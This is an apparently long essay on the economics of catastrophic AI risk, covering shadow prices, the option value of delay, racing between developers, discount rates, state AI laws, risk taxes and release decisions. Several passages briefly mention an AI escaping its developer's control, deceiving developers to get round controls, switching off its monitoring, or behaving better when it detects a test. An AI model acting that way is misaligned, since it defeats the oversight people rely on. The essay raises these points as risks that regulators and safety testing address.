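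The same AI model can be both valuable and dangerous. A model that finds software flaws may earn its developer $1 billion and also help criminals. Walker and colleagues point out that when something affects both current benefits and the chance of a collapse, its shadow price must include both effects. An AI model could therefore have a high market price and a negative shadow price.

### Small changes and large losses

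Shadow prices apply to small changes. If the fishing town loses one tonne of fish, $1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the loss. If it loses all 2,000 tonnes, the loss is probably far more than $2 million, because no fish would be left for the stock to recover from. UNEP acknowledges a similar weakness in its figures, which value whole forests at a rate that applies only to a small part of them.

In the AI illustration, 600 is the value of the lost assets at today's prices, but people who have lost most of what they had would value each remaining dollar more. If the catastrophe cuts consumption by 60%, the loss of wellbeing on the curve Jones uses when θ is 2 is as bad as losing 1,500 at today's prices. Each extra percentage point of risk then costs 15 instead of 6, and wealth falls by 10 over the year instead of 1.

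On Jones's figures, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a catastrophe that kills everyone is equivalent to a loss of 6,000. That is six times the illustration's figure for the country's total wealth, which excludes health capital.

Safety can still have a shadow price. Usually only the probability of extinction changes from one year to the next, and a small change in that probability can have a sensible price even though extinction would be a total loss. But economists have to calculate that loss separately, from people's wellbeing, and can't get it by adding up the market value of everything that would be destroyed.

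### Whether machines can replace safety

Adding all assets into one total implies that more of one can make up for less of another. Economists call a path weakly sustainable if total wealth doesn't fall, even if some assets shrink. Defenders of strong sustainability argue that some assets have no real replacement, so people must preserve each of them separately.

Suppose net investment is 7 a year and the chance of the 600 loss rises by one percentage point every year. Each additional point reduces wealth by 6, so wealth rises by 1 a year and the path is weakly sustainable. But after 50 years the country has 350 more in machines and other assets and a 51% chance of catastrophe, which most people would not call sustainable.

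A defender of inclusive wealth can reply that the price was too low. If the loss is worth 1,500, each point costs 15 and wealth falls by 8 every year, a clear warning. In theory, a high enough shadow price can represent any degree of irreplaceability. Dasgupta notes that sacred objects would have an unlimited shadow price, and that American and British laws on endangered species in effect assign one to each species. But an unlimited price for safety would bring back the problem in Weitzman's dismal theorem, in which society gives up nearly everything for a tiny reduction in risk.

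The people who build these accounts don't have the right prices. The World Bank writes that its method implicitly assumes all assets are highly substitutable, and that this assumption is unlikely to hold as natural resources become scarce. Its *Revisiting comprehensive wealth* describes experimental estimates that allow for limited substitution, but says they need more research before they change the main figures. These estimates concern assets such as farmland and clean water, which economists have studied for much longer than AI safeguards.

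Safeguards may not be good substitutes for one another. Dasgupta argues that nature's regulating services, such as a stable climate and healthy soil, depend on each other, so badly disrupting one disrupts the rest. Similarly, a monitoring system that detects a dangerous AI agent is of little use if nobody has the authority to shut the agent down. An accountant who values the two separately and adds them up will miss that a country with plenty of one and none of the other is barely protected.

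### One total, separate limits or a dashboard

A government could replace the single total with a limit on each serious risk, or publish separate indicators and leave the trade-offs to ministers and voters. The choice of method can change which policy looks best. In this version of the illustration, the chance of catastrophe again starts at 1%.

| Policy | Net investment | Chance of catastrophe afterwards | Change in wealth if the loss is 600 | Change in wealth if the loss is 1,500 |
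|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 1% | +2 | +2 |
| Medium | 5 | 2% | −1 | −10 |
| Fast | 10 | 2% | +4 | −5 |

If the loss is 600, a government that wants the highest total will choose the fast policy. A government that has decided the risk must not exceed 1.5% will choose the slow one. A dashboard would show the investment and the risk side by side without ranking the policies.

The advantage of the total is that people have to state how much growth would justify how much danger. With a limit, that judgement is implicit in the choice of 1.5%, and a country gets no credit for reducing the risk from 1.4% to 0.1%. But under a limit, a good year for investment can't cancel out a rise in the danger. A limit on the probability of catastrophe still depends on an estimate of that probability, so it would be easier to enforce a limit on something people can observe, such as the release of models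 that outsiders haven't tested.

Dasgupta himself doesn't expect national statistical offices to produce full inclusive wealth accounts, because the prices are often contentious and the stocks are hard to measure. For nature, he thinks they can at best describe its condition, such as whether an ecosystem is healthier than it was a year ago.

The prices for AI safety are at least as contentious, so a dashboard is probably the most that statisticians could publish regularly. The wealth calculation is more useful for single decisions where someone can estimate the change in risk. For example, Walker and colleagues calculated that pumps able to lower the groundwater by another metre would be worth $46 million with normal rainfall and $57 million in a continued drought. If the pumps cost $20 million, the region should buy them in either case. With normal rainfall, it should still buy them if the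 true benefit is only half the estimate, but not if the benefit is about $18 million, as the researchers' least favourable curve implies.

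## Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

A region deciding whether to buy pumps can also wait a year to see whether the drought continues. Waiting has a downside, but it can still be the best choice when people will soon know more and can't reverse what they do now.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that planners will favour developing wild land too much if they compare only developing now with never developing, because they ignore the chance to decide later with better information. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step.

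### A worked example

Suppose a government can approve an AI system now or next year. Using it now yields an immediate benefit of 10. From next year, it yields a benefit of 60 if it is safe, which is 90% likely, or a loss of 200 if it is dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + (90% × 60) − (10% × 200) | 44 |
| Wait, and learn whether it is safe | 90% × 60 | 54 |
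| Deploy now, and undo it before any loss | 10 + (90% × 60) | 64 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | (90% × 60) − (10% × 200) | 34 |

Deploying now is worth 44, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth 54 if people find out in the meantime whether the system is safe. The value of that information, called the quasi-option value, is 20, the difference between waiting with learning (54) and waiting without it (34). This exceeds the 10 of income lost by waiting. All these figures are plain averages, so the result doesn't depend on risk aversion.

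Judging the decision by this year's GDP would lead to the wrong choice. A country that deployed at once would produce 10 more this year, even though deploying at once was worth 10 less than waiting.

Waiting is best here only because people can't undo the deployment and can learn without it. If they could undo it in time, they should deploy now. They should also deploy now if they would learn nothing during the year, since 44 is more than 34. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not people act, which Hanemann (1985) calls "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*.

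In practice both conditions may hold only partly. If a test catches half of all dangerous systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 44, the same as deploying now. Even a perfect test isn't worth the 10 of income lost by waiting if the chance of danger is below 5%.

If people can choose how much to deploy, the case for caution applies less generally. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the case fails for people who strongly prefer steady consumption over time, but also suggests that the irreversibility effect is more common than economists had recognised.

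### A model of slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If a disaster happens, half of the industries using the new technology can't switch back. People learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how little they use the technology.

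Their illustration assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it has about a 5% chance of arriving each year and would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output. As years pass without a disaster, people lower their estimate of the chance that one is coming from 20% to about 8% after twenty years and 3% after forty. The industries with the least potential for harm switch first.

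If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. By their formula, the first industries switch sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones wait longer because the damage grows with the technology's power, while most of the benefit is so far in the future that a short delay reduces it only slightly. Where the possible damage is smaller than the industry's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

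Companies in the model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, the damage is four times a company's output, but the company counts only half of it. Full adoption then takes about 30 or 40 years instead of 40 or 60.

These dates are not a sensible timetable for AI. The two technologies start out equally good, so society loses nothing at first by waiting. The model also assumes that a coming disaster would appear within twenty years on average, so people learn a fair amount from each year without one. If the danger could stay hidden for much longer, they would learn more slowly. The model doesn't work if growth exceeds the 4% discount rate, so it can't represent the explosive growth that some people expect from AI.

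### When people learn by using AI

Some harms of AI may appear only once people use it. A laboratory test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether students who have one will stop trying, or will eventually learn more by using it as a personal tutor. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that when harms are discovered through use, faster adoption can be better than delay.

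His model has two periods. The more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose AI yields 10 in each period but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 50 of damage in each period of use. Using it for one period loses 5 on average (10 − 30% × 50), but people then know whether it is harmful. If they can stop using it when it is, the second period is worth 7 on average (70% × 10), so trying AI yields an average net gain of 2.

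The table gives the best level of use in the first period for these payoffs, without discounting. The last column assumes a perfect laboratory test that takes one period. (Some formulas in Gans's 2024 draft contain algebra errors, so these figures come directly from the payoffs.)

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning in the lab, irreversible |
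|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of harm is 15%, people who can't reverse their decision should wait when laboratory research can show whether AI is harmful, but use AI fairly widely when they can learn this only from experience. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people learn.

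Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he notes have precedents. Societies can learn from such harms and respond, but his argument for using AI in order to discover its dangers doesn't extend to human extinction, because no one would be left to learn from it.

A small trial sometimes combines the advantages of acting and waiting. In the government's example, a trial at a tenth of full scale yields 1 today and risks a loss of 20 instead of 200. If it reveals whether the system is safe, it is worth 53 (1 + 54 − 2), almost as much as waiting for a perfect test. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case for companies that buy AI. But if a single copy could cause the whole loss, for example by escaping its developer's control, the trial carries the same risk as full deployment while earning less, and it is worth only 35.

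In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time. They recommend that regulators limit how far a technology may advance by each date and revise the limit as evidence arrives. Companies may go slower if they know of a danger that regulators don't know about. Under the paper's assumptions, this policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the companies have learned privately.

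They don't say where the limit should be, but they think the 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, was premature in hindsight. They write that later systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. What people learned is a good reason to consider the letter premature, but the lack of harm is a weaker reason because so few years have passed.

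### Irreversible harm and irreversible adoption

A loss can be irreversible because people can't repair the harm or because they can't stop using the system that causes it. A model that helps somebody release a deadly virus does irreversible harm even if its developer switches it off an hour later. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, by contrast, that schools may never be able to withdraw chatbots, even if chatbots prove to harm learning. The damage would then continue year after year, though it might be modest in any one year.

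Their model and Gans's are about adoption, where an industry that switches back suffers no further damage, so the ability to withdraw is very valuable. If spending 5 to keep the old system running and the staff trained guaranteed that the government in the example could switch back before any loss, deploying now would be worth 59, more than waiting. A backup system would not help with a virus.

Dependence on AI can also build up without anyone choosing it. One company dismisses the staff who knew the old method, another stops maintaining its old software, and each decision looks reasonable by itself. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor designs, and designs that might have been safer fell behind. He would fund several approaches to AI so that people have something to switch to. If society became so dependent on AI that it could no longer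 correct its course, that dependence would itself be an irreversible harm.

Releasing an open-weight model is hard to reverse because the developer can't recall the copies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a delay in which selected defenders get access first. The delay has a yearly cost, so it is justified only if the defenders' head start prevents enough harm to outweigh that cost.

### What a delay can buy

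Waiting can also give researchers time to make a system safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a leading AI company that needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If it proceeds at full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the company can delay by at most 12 months.

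In one of Gan's policies, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power quadruples every year, the delayed schedule needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company uses the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two years.

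The policy depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. To keep the monthly risk near 1%, researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If their work were less than 57% as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The scenario uses the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, rather than estimates from data. A pause also leaves existing models in use, so some danger continues while people wait.

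### Lives lost while waiting

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it means that some people will die whom it could have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Counting only people alive now, he calculates that if AI raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. Longer lives also did much to raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model.

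The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, a conclusion few people would accept. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

In many of his scenarios, Bostrom recommends that developers move quickly until they have the system, then pause for months or a few years before launching it, because safety improves fastest when they can study the system directly. He also prefers basing the launch decision on test results over fixing a date in advance, which follows the logic of option value.

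His model probably overstates the harm of short delays. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and there is no discounting, people should launch almost immediately at a 2.5% death rate but wait about ten years at 0.75%.

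Bostrom also lists ways that a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may refuse a second pause when they need one. AI work may move to military programmes or less careful countries. And if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may advance dangerously fast when the pause ends.

### Rivals who do not wait

Waiting is worth less if a rival deploys anyway. Suppose two companies have the same system, and one deployment is enough to cause the loss of 200 for both. Each company's average result is:

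| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 54 | 34 |
| Company deploys | 44 | 44 |

Each should wait if the other waits and otherwise deploy. But if deploying alone also took business worth 15 from the rival, it would be worth 59, and neither would wait.

In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and model the problem. In their model, companies stop at a definite point when the risk is high enough and they can see immediately that a rival has stopped. Both may keep going until disaster is certain if they find out too slowly, or if each thinks the other might never stop, whatever the danger.

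Six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026). Without such cooperation, an American company that stopped developing AI would have little assurance that a Chinese rival had stopped too.

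## What different accounting would change for governments

Governments can take AI risk into account in domestic policy without waiting for an agreement with their rivals. New statistics alone would probably change few of their decisions. Changes to spending rules and laws would matter more, because officials and companies have to follow them.

### The UN's 31 indicators

*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators for countries to publish alongside GDP. The group says AI could speed up productivity growth but could also bring mass unemployment and new weapons, and calls it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone.

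Yet none of the 31 indicators, which include household income, homicides, loneliness and trust in other people, would register a rise in catastrophic AI risk before the harm happened. If AI made a biological attack more likely, all of them could stay the same until the day of the attack. One indicator records whether people feel safe walking alone after dark, which has more to do with street crime. Another measures people's computer skills rather than what computers can do.

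Healthy life expectancy is on the list, but it would also miss the danger. Suppose everyone in a country would otherwise live to exactly 80, and there is a 0.2% chance of human extinction each year. A newborn can then expect to live about 74 years, but the official figure, based on past deaths, would still be 80.

The list includes greenhouse gas emissions, which give governments early warning of climate change because they rise long before most of the damage. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. The experts also left out "enablers" of progress, such as well-governed technology, because they wanted only indicators of outcomes. This makes the list easier to interpret but excludes most safeguards, because a successful safeguard has no visible outcome.

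Many of the figures would also arrive too late to help with AI. In early 2026, the newest international data on healthy life expectancy were for 2021, and those on air pollution in cities were for 2019.

The experts recommend further indicators of how countries affect one another, including through security and technology, and give "cyberactivity" as an example. A measure of AI risk would fit best among these, because a dangerous model can harm people far from the country that built it.

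Countries are negotiating over the proposals in talks that resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia and should lead to a General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 2026). Some participants want a single headline number to compare with GDP, some want a few, and others want none. The experts could not agree either, and described two possibilities: household income adjusted for inequality, and a broader index that also lowers a country's score for problems such as poor health or pollution. The United Nations University considers a headline index critical because scattered indicators often fail to influence decisions.

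Neither version of the index would help governments with catastrophic AI risk, because one omits the risk, as GDP does, and the other would rise or fall depending on whose estimate of the risk the statisticians chose.

### Accounts for the AI industry

Korinek and McKelvey propose an AI satellite account that would report figures like theirs on computing and output alongside GDP. Their method starts from the computing power that companies use, so it counts free chatbots, which revenue-based figures leave out.

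The account would help a finance ministry that wanted to tax computing power or AI services, since official statistics can't currently show how much such a tax would raise. Korinek and McKelvey want governments to start work on it soon. Statisticians took decades to begin counting research and development as investment after the change was first proposed.

The most useful figure in the account for judging risk might be how AI companies divide their computing power between research and serving customers, which nobody outside the companies now knows. A sudden shift towards research could be an early sign that AI development is about to speed up. But the account would still omit safeguards, so two countries could have identical AI accounts even if only one of them tested its models.

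### How spending rules treat catastrophes

British officials use the Green Book, a Treasury guide, to compare the costs and benefits of public projects. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), they discount most future benefits at 3.5% a year: 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people will probably be richer, and 1% for "catastrophic risk", an allowance for unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out. At this rate, £1 of benefit in 30 years counts for 36p today. The rate for health and lives is 1.5%, so a life saved in 30 years counts for 64% of a life saved now.

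The Treasury applies the same 1% allowance for catastrophe to a hospital, a data centre and a stockpile of vaccines, as if no project could change the risk. A project that makes a catastrophe more likely is therefore not penalised, while a project that prevents one has its future benefits reduced like any other. The allowance also covers ordinary economic risk, and the Treasury doesn't intend it as a literal yearly probability of catastrophe, which would imply a 63% chance within a century.

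In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) complain that the 1% mixes existential risk, individual deaths and the risk of obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They would keep the 1% but justify it by the fact that most public projects bring the most benefit when the economy is doing well and people need it least. Added to a basic rate of 2%, this gives a discount rate of 3%.

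For "social insurance" projects, which pay off mainly when society is in serious trouble, they recommend a discount rate of 1.5%. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defence against the largest terrorist attacks. The rate is lower because a pound is worth more to people after a disaster, when these projects would help them. A system for shutting down dangerous AI agents might qualify.

The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the discount rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, says the new headline rate is 3%.

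Suppose an AI safety project costs £500 million now and lowers the chance of a £100 billion loss in 30 years' time. The table shows what that benefit is worth today.

| Cut in the chance of the loss (percentage points) | Discounted at 3.5% | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £178 million | £206 million | £320 million |
| 1 | £356 million | £412 million | £640 million |
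| 2 | £713 million | £824 million | £1,280 million |

If the project cuts the chance by 1 point, it is worth its cost only at the special 1.5% rate. At half a point it fails at every rate, and at 2 points it passes at every rate. So doubling or halving the estimated effect matters more than the choice of discount rate, and estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of two. The rate matters even less if the loss might come soon, because a benefit five years away keeps 84% of its value at 3.5% and 93% at 1.5%.

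Freeman and Groom don't think a standard discount rate suits the very largest projects, which might change the growth rate of the whole economy. They recommend a full analysis of people's welfare for those projects, and methods that put a value on keeping options open for irreversible effects. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), from the British actuaries' professional body, the IFoA, welcomes the new attention to resilience but warns that practical, consistent methods for including it are still hard to develop.

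Officials can consider a danger without putting a price on it. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) says that under the new Green Book, no single summary number is enough to judge value for money, and decision makers must also weigh risks and costs that nobody can express in pounds. A minister could therefore already reject an AI project with excellent financial returns because it was too dangerous.

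American rules give less weight to the distant future. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guide to analysing regulations, under which agencies should show results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. A benefit 30 years away counts for 13% of its value at 7%, compared with 55% at the 2% rate used in the 2023 version. The 2003 guide has no special rate for protection against disasters. However, agencies should formally analyse uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, and they may count the value of waiting for better information.

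### What governments spend on AI safety

Britain's 2026 package included £120 million for its AI Security Institute. Jones's more modest proposal for the United States was $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP. The same share of Britain's GDP of roughly £3 trillion would be £10 billion a year, more than 80 times the institute's funding even if it spent the full £120 million in one year. The 8% of GDP from Jones's simulations, which is probably too high, would be about £240 billion a year. The American government has spent less than the British. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI safety institute, one ten-thousandth of the $100 billion Jones proposed.

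Whether governments spend too little depends on what the money achieves, so the size of the gap doesn't prove that they do. British transport officials value preventing a death at a little over £2 million. At £2 million for each of about 69 million people, the institute's £120 million is worth spending if it lowers the chance of everyone in Britain dying by about one in a million. That seems a fairly easy test for an organisation that looks for dangerous abilities in new models. To be worthwhile, spending £10 billion a year would have to lower the chance by about 1 in 14,000 every year. It might, but Britain has limited influence because companies in other countries build most of the leading models.

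These calculations leave out lives saved abroad, and counting them would strengthen the case for spending. They also leave out what AI companies themselves spend on safety. Public money would achieve less if it replaced some of that spending.

### Laws that define harm

American states have begun to regulate catastrophic AI risk without using any measure of economic output. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

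- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information already public in a similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

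A loss of $1 billion is about 0.003% of American GDP, so a disaster could easily meet California's definition without showing up in the growth figures. But the definition has no levels above that threshold, so a $1 billion cyberattack falls in the same category as human extinction. It requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't set a minimum probability. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition also leaves out a gradual loss of human control over the economy and government.

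California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many other near misses would go unreported. Large developers must also regularly send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials could learn about a danger from those summaries before a model goes on sale.

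New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan, but compliance does not show that the plan is adequate.

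Revenue and training compute still determine who has to comply. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The compute threshold is easy to check, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, so the law may not cover some of the most capable models.

### Stress tests, taxes and insurance

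Governments could go further by making companies prove that their safeguards work, or by making them pay for the risks they create, and each approach needs a different number.

A stress test needs a pass mark but no estimate of how likely the scenario is. In 2025, the Federal Reserve tested how 22 large American banks would cope if unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by a third. It calculated that they would lose about $550 billion and still have more than the minimum capital. An AI regulator could assume that an agent tries to switch off its monitoring, and require the safeguards to stop it thousands of times in a row. But the regulator has to think of the right scenarios, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

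A risk tax needs both a probability and a value for the harm. The company in the earlier example has a new model with a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The company could halve the risk with $1 billion of testing, but has too little financial reason to do so. If the government charged it for the expected harm before release, the bill would be $5 billion. Testing would cut the bill by $2.5 billion, so the company would run the tests.

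If the regulator wrongly put the chance at 0.01%, testing would save the company only $0.25 billion in tax, and the company would skip it. If the regulator put it at 1%, the tax would be $50 billion, and the company might abandon a valuable product. A tax can at least cover extinction, because the government collects it in advance. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the tax on a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans would be $3.4 billion. But if the regulator's estimate of the chance were ten times too high or too low, the tax would be too.

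If governments make insurance compulsory, they have to set a minimum amount of cover, and insurers then estimate the probability of a disaster. If the law required $10 billion of cover, a fair premium for the same model would be $10 million. Halving the risk would save $5 million, far too little to justify $1 billion of testing. For insurance to have the same effect as the tax, the company would need $5 trillion of cover, which no insurer could provide. Compulsory insurance would still help compensate victims of smaller disasters.

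Stress tests are the most practical of the three for now, because outsiders can check whether a safeguard passed. A tax would deal with the incentives better if regulators had a reliable estimate of the risk, but they don't have one.

### Whether new figures would change anything

California wrote its law without a new version of GDP, and the Green Book already lets ministers consider dangers that nobody has priced. Since the national accounts don't prevent good regulation, critics can reasonably conclude that governments should leave the accounts unchanged and regulate AI risk separately.

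Budgets are harder to separate from economic figures, because a finance minister usually has a growth estimate for a data centre subsidy but no comparable estimate for safety testing. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh proposes asking how each policy affects the hazard rate, as well as jobs and growth. Officials could answer this in a paragraph of the policy proposal, even if they can say only that the risk would probably rise by an unknown amount.

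Earlier efforts to supplement GDP with new indicators have also had "limited political traction", as the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP acknowledges. These efforts lasted where governments built the indicators into budgets and routine work, as in Ireland, New Zealand and Italy. Britain already tracks 59 wellbeing indicators, according to the United Nations, but ministers still present AI mainly as a source of growth. By contrast, officials must use the discount rate whenever they appraise a long-term project, so a small change in it can affect many decisions.

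Weak estimates are also easy to manipulate. A minister who wants a data centre can commission a low estimate of AI risk, and an agency that wants a bigger budget can commission a high one. Participants in the UN group's consultations warned against politically sensitive or disputed indicators, and the probability of an AI catastrophe is both. Growth forecasts have the same weakness. Britain's £400 billion figure, for example, came from a study commissioned by Google. But people can later compare a growth forecast with what happened.

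Freeman and Groom would stop public bodies from choosing their own discount rates. Governments could similarly have an independent body publish one range of AI risk estimates for every department to use. A single figure would hide how much experts disagree. Even with a shared range, ministers could quote whichever end suited them. It is harder to dispute whether outsiders tested a model before its release, or whether its developer reported an incident within 15 days.

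## What different accounting would change for AI companies

Without waiting for governments, AI companies could account for risk by subtracting the harm they expect to cause others from the profit they expect to make. The leading companies now judge their progress mostly by revenue, and their safety rules depend mostly on what a model can do, not on how likely it is to cause a disaster.

### Revenue, profit and work as goals

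*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, shows that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's alone was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In November, Parekh's *AI* (2026) put OpenAI's at about $70 billion.

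Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year, so an extra $100 million of usage charges in those 28 days adds $1.3 billion to the total. The company recorded $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. Its annualized figure is higher than that, and the company warns that it is not a forecast.

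Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has since taken on $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and some contracts require the company to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Delaying a release would therefore reduce income while these payments would still be due. But Anthropic could afford a delay, since it has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

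For a time, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used profit to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft would lose its rights to new OpenAI technology once AGI arrived, so the companies needed a more precise definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a report that the systems also had to be able to generate about $100 billion for early investors.

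In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. This wording apparently ended the AGI clause in their agreement, as Willison (2026) concludes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

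The $100 billion test was a way of dividing money between investors, so it is unfair to treat it as OpenAI's view of what makes AI good for people. It was also a poor test of capability, because a company might earn $100 billion from a fairly narrow product, or nothing from a very powerful system that it kept for its own research.

OpenAI also tests models directly on paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The best models of the time produced work approaching the quality of that supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. This is good evidence of the models' usefulness, but not of their safety.

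### A release decision

Suppose a company expects to make $4 billion from releasing a new model, after paying any damages, but the release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the release would on average benefit shareholders but leave people as a whole $6 billion worse off.

The company could instead sell the model only to customers it has vetted. Suppose this would bring in $1.5 billion and carry a tenth of the risk.

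| Chance of disaster with full release | Expected harm with full release ($ billion) | Full release: profit minus harm ($ billion) | Restricted release: profit minus harm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | +3 | +1.4 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 0 | +1.1 |
| 1% | 10 | −6 | +0.5 |
| 5% | 50 | −46 | −3.5 |

Full release is best if the chance of disaster is below about 0.28%, and restricted release is best between 0.28% and 1.5%. Above that, the company should keep the model to itself. Full release has the highest unadjusted profit in every row.

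Adjusted profit also leaves out benefits to other people. If customers gained $8 billion more from the full release than they paid for it, the release would be worth $2 billion even at a 1% risk. Restricted release might still be better, since it would be worth $3.5 billion if its customers gained $3 billion more than they paid.

A company that wanted to decide this way would need to estimate the chance of disaster, the size of the harm, the benefits to outsiders, and what would happen if it did not release the model. The chance of disaster is usually the hardest to estimate.

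### How risk models work

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of how AI might increase the harm from cyberattacks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, such as ransomware attacks on small companies.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
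3. Estimate these numbers for a world where attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how an AI with a given score would change each number.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the expected yearly harm.

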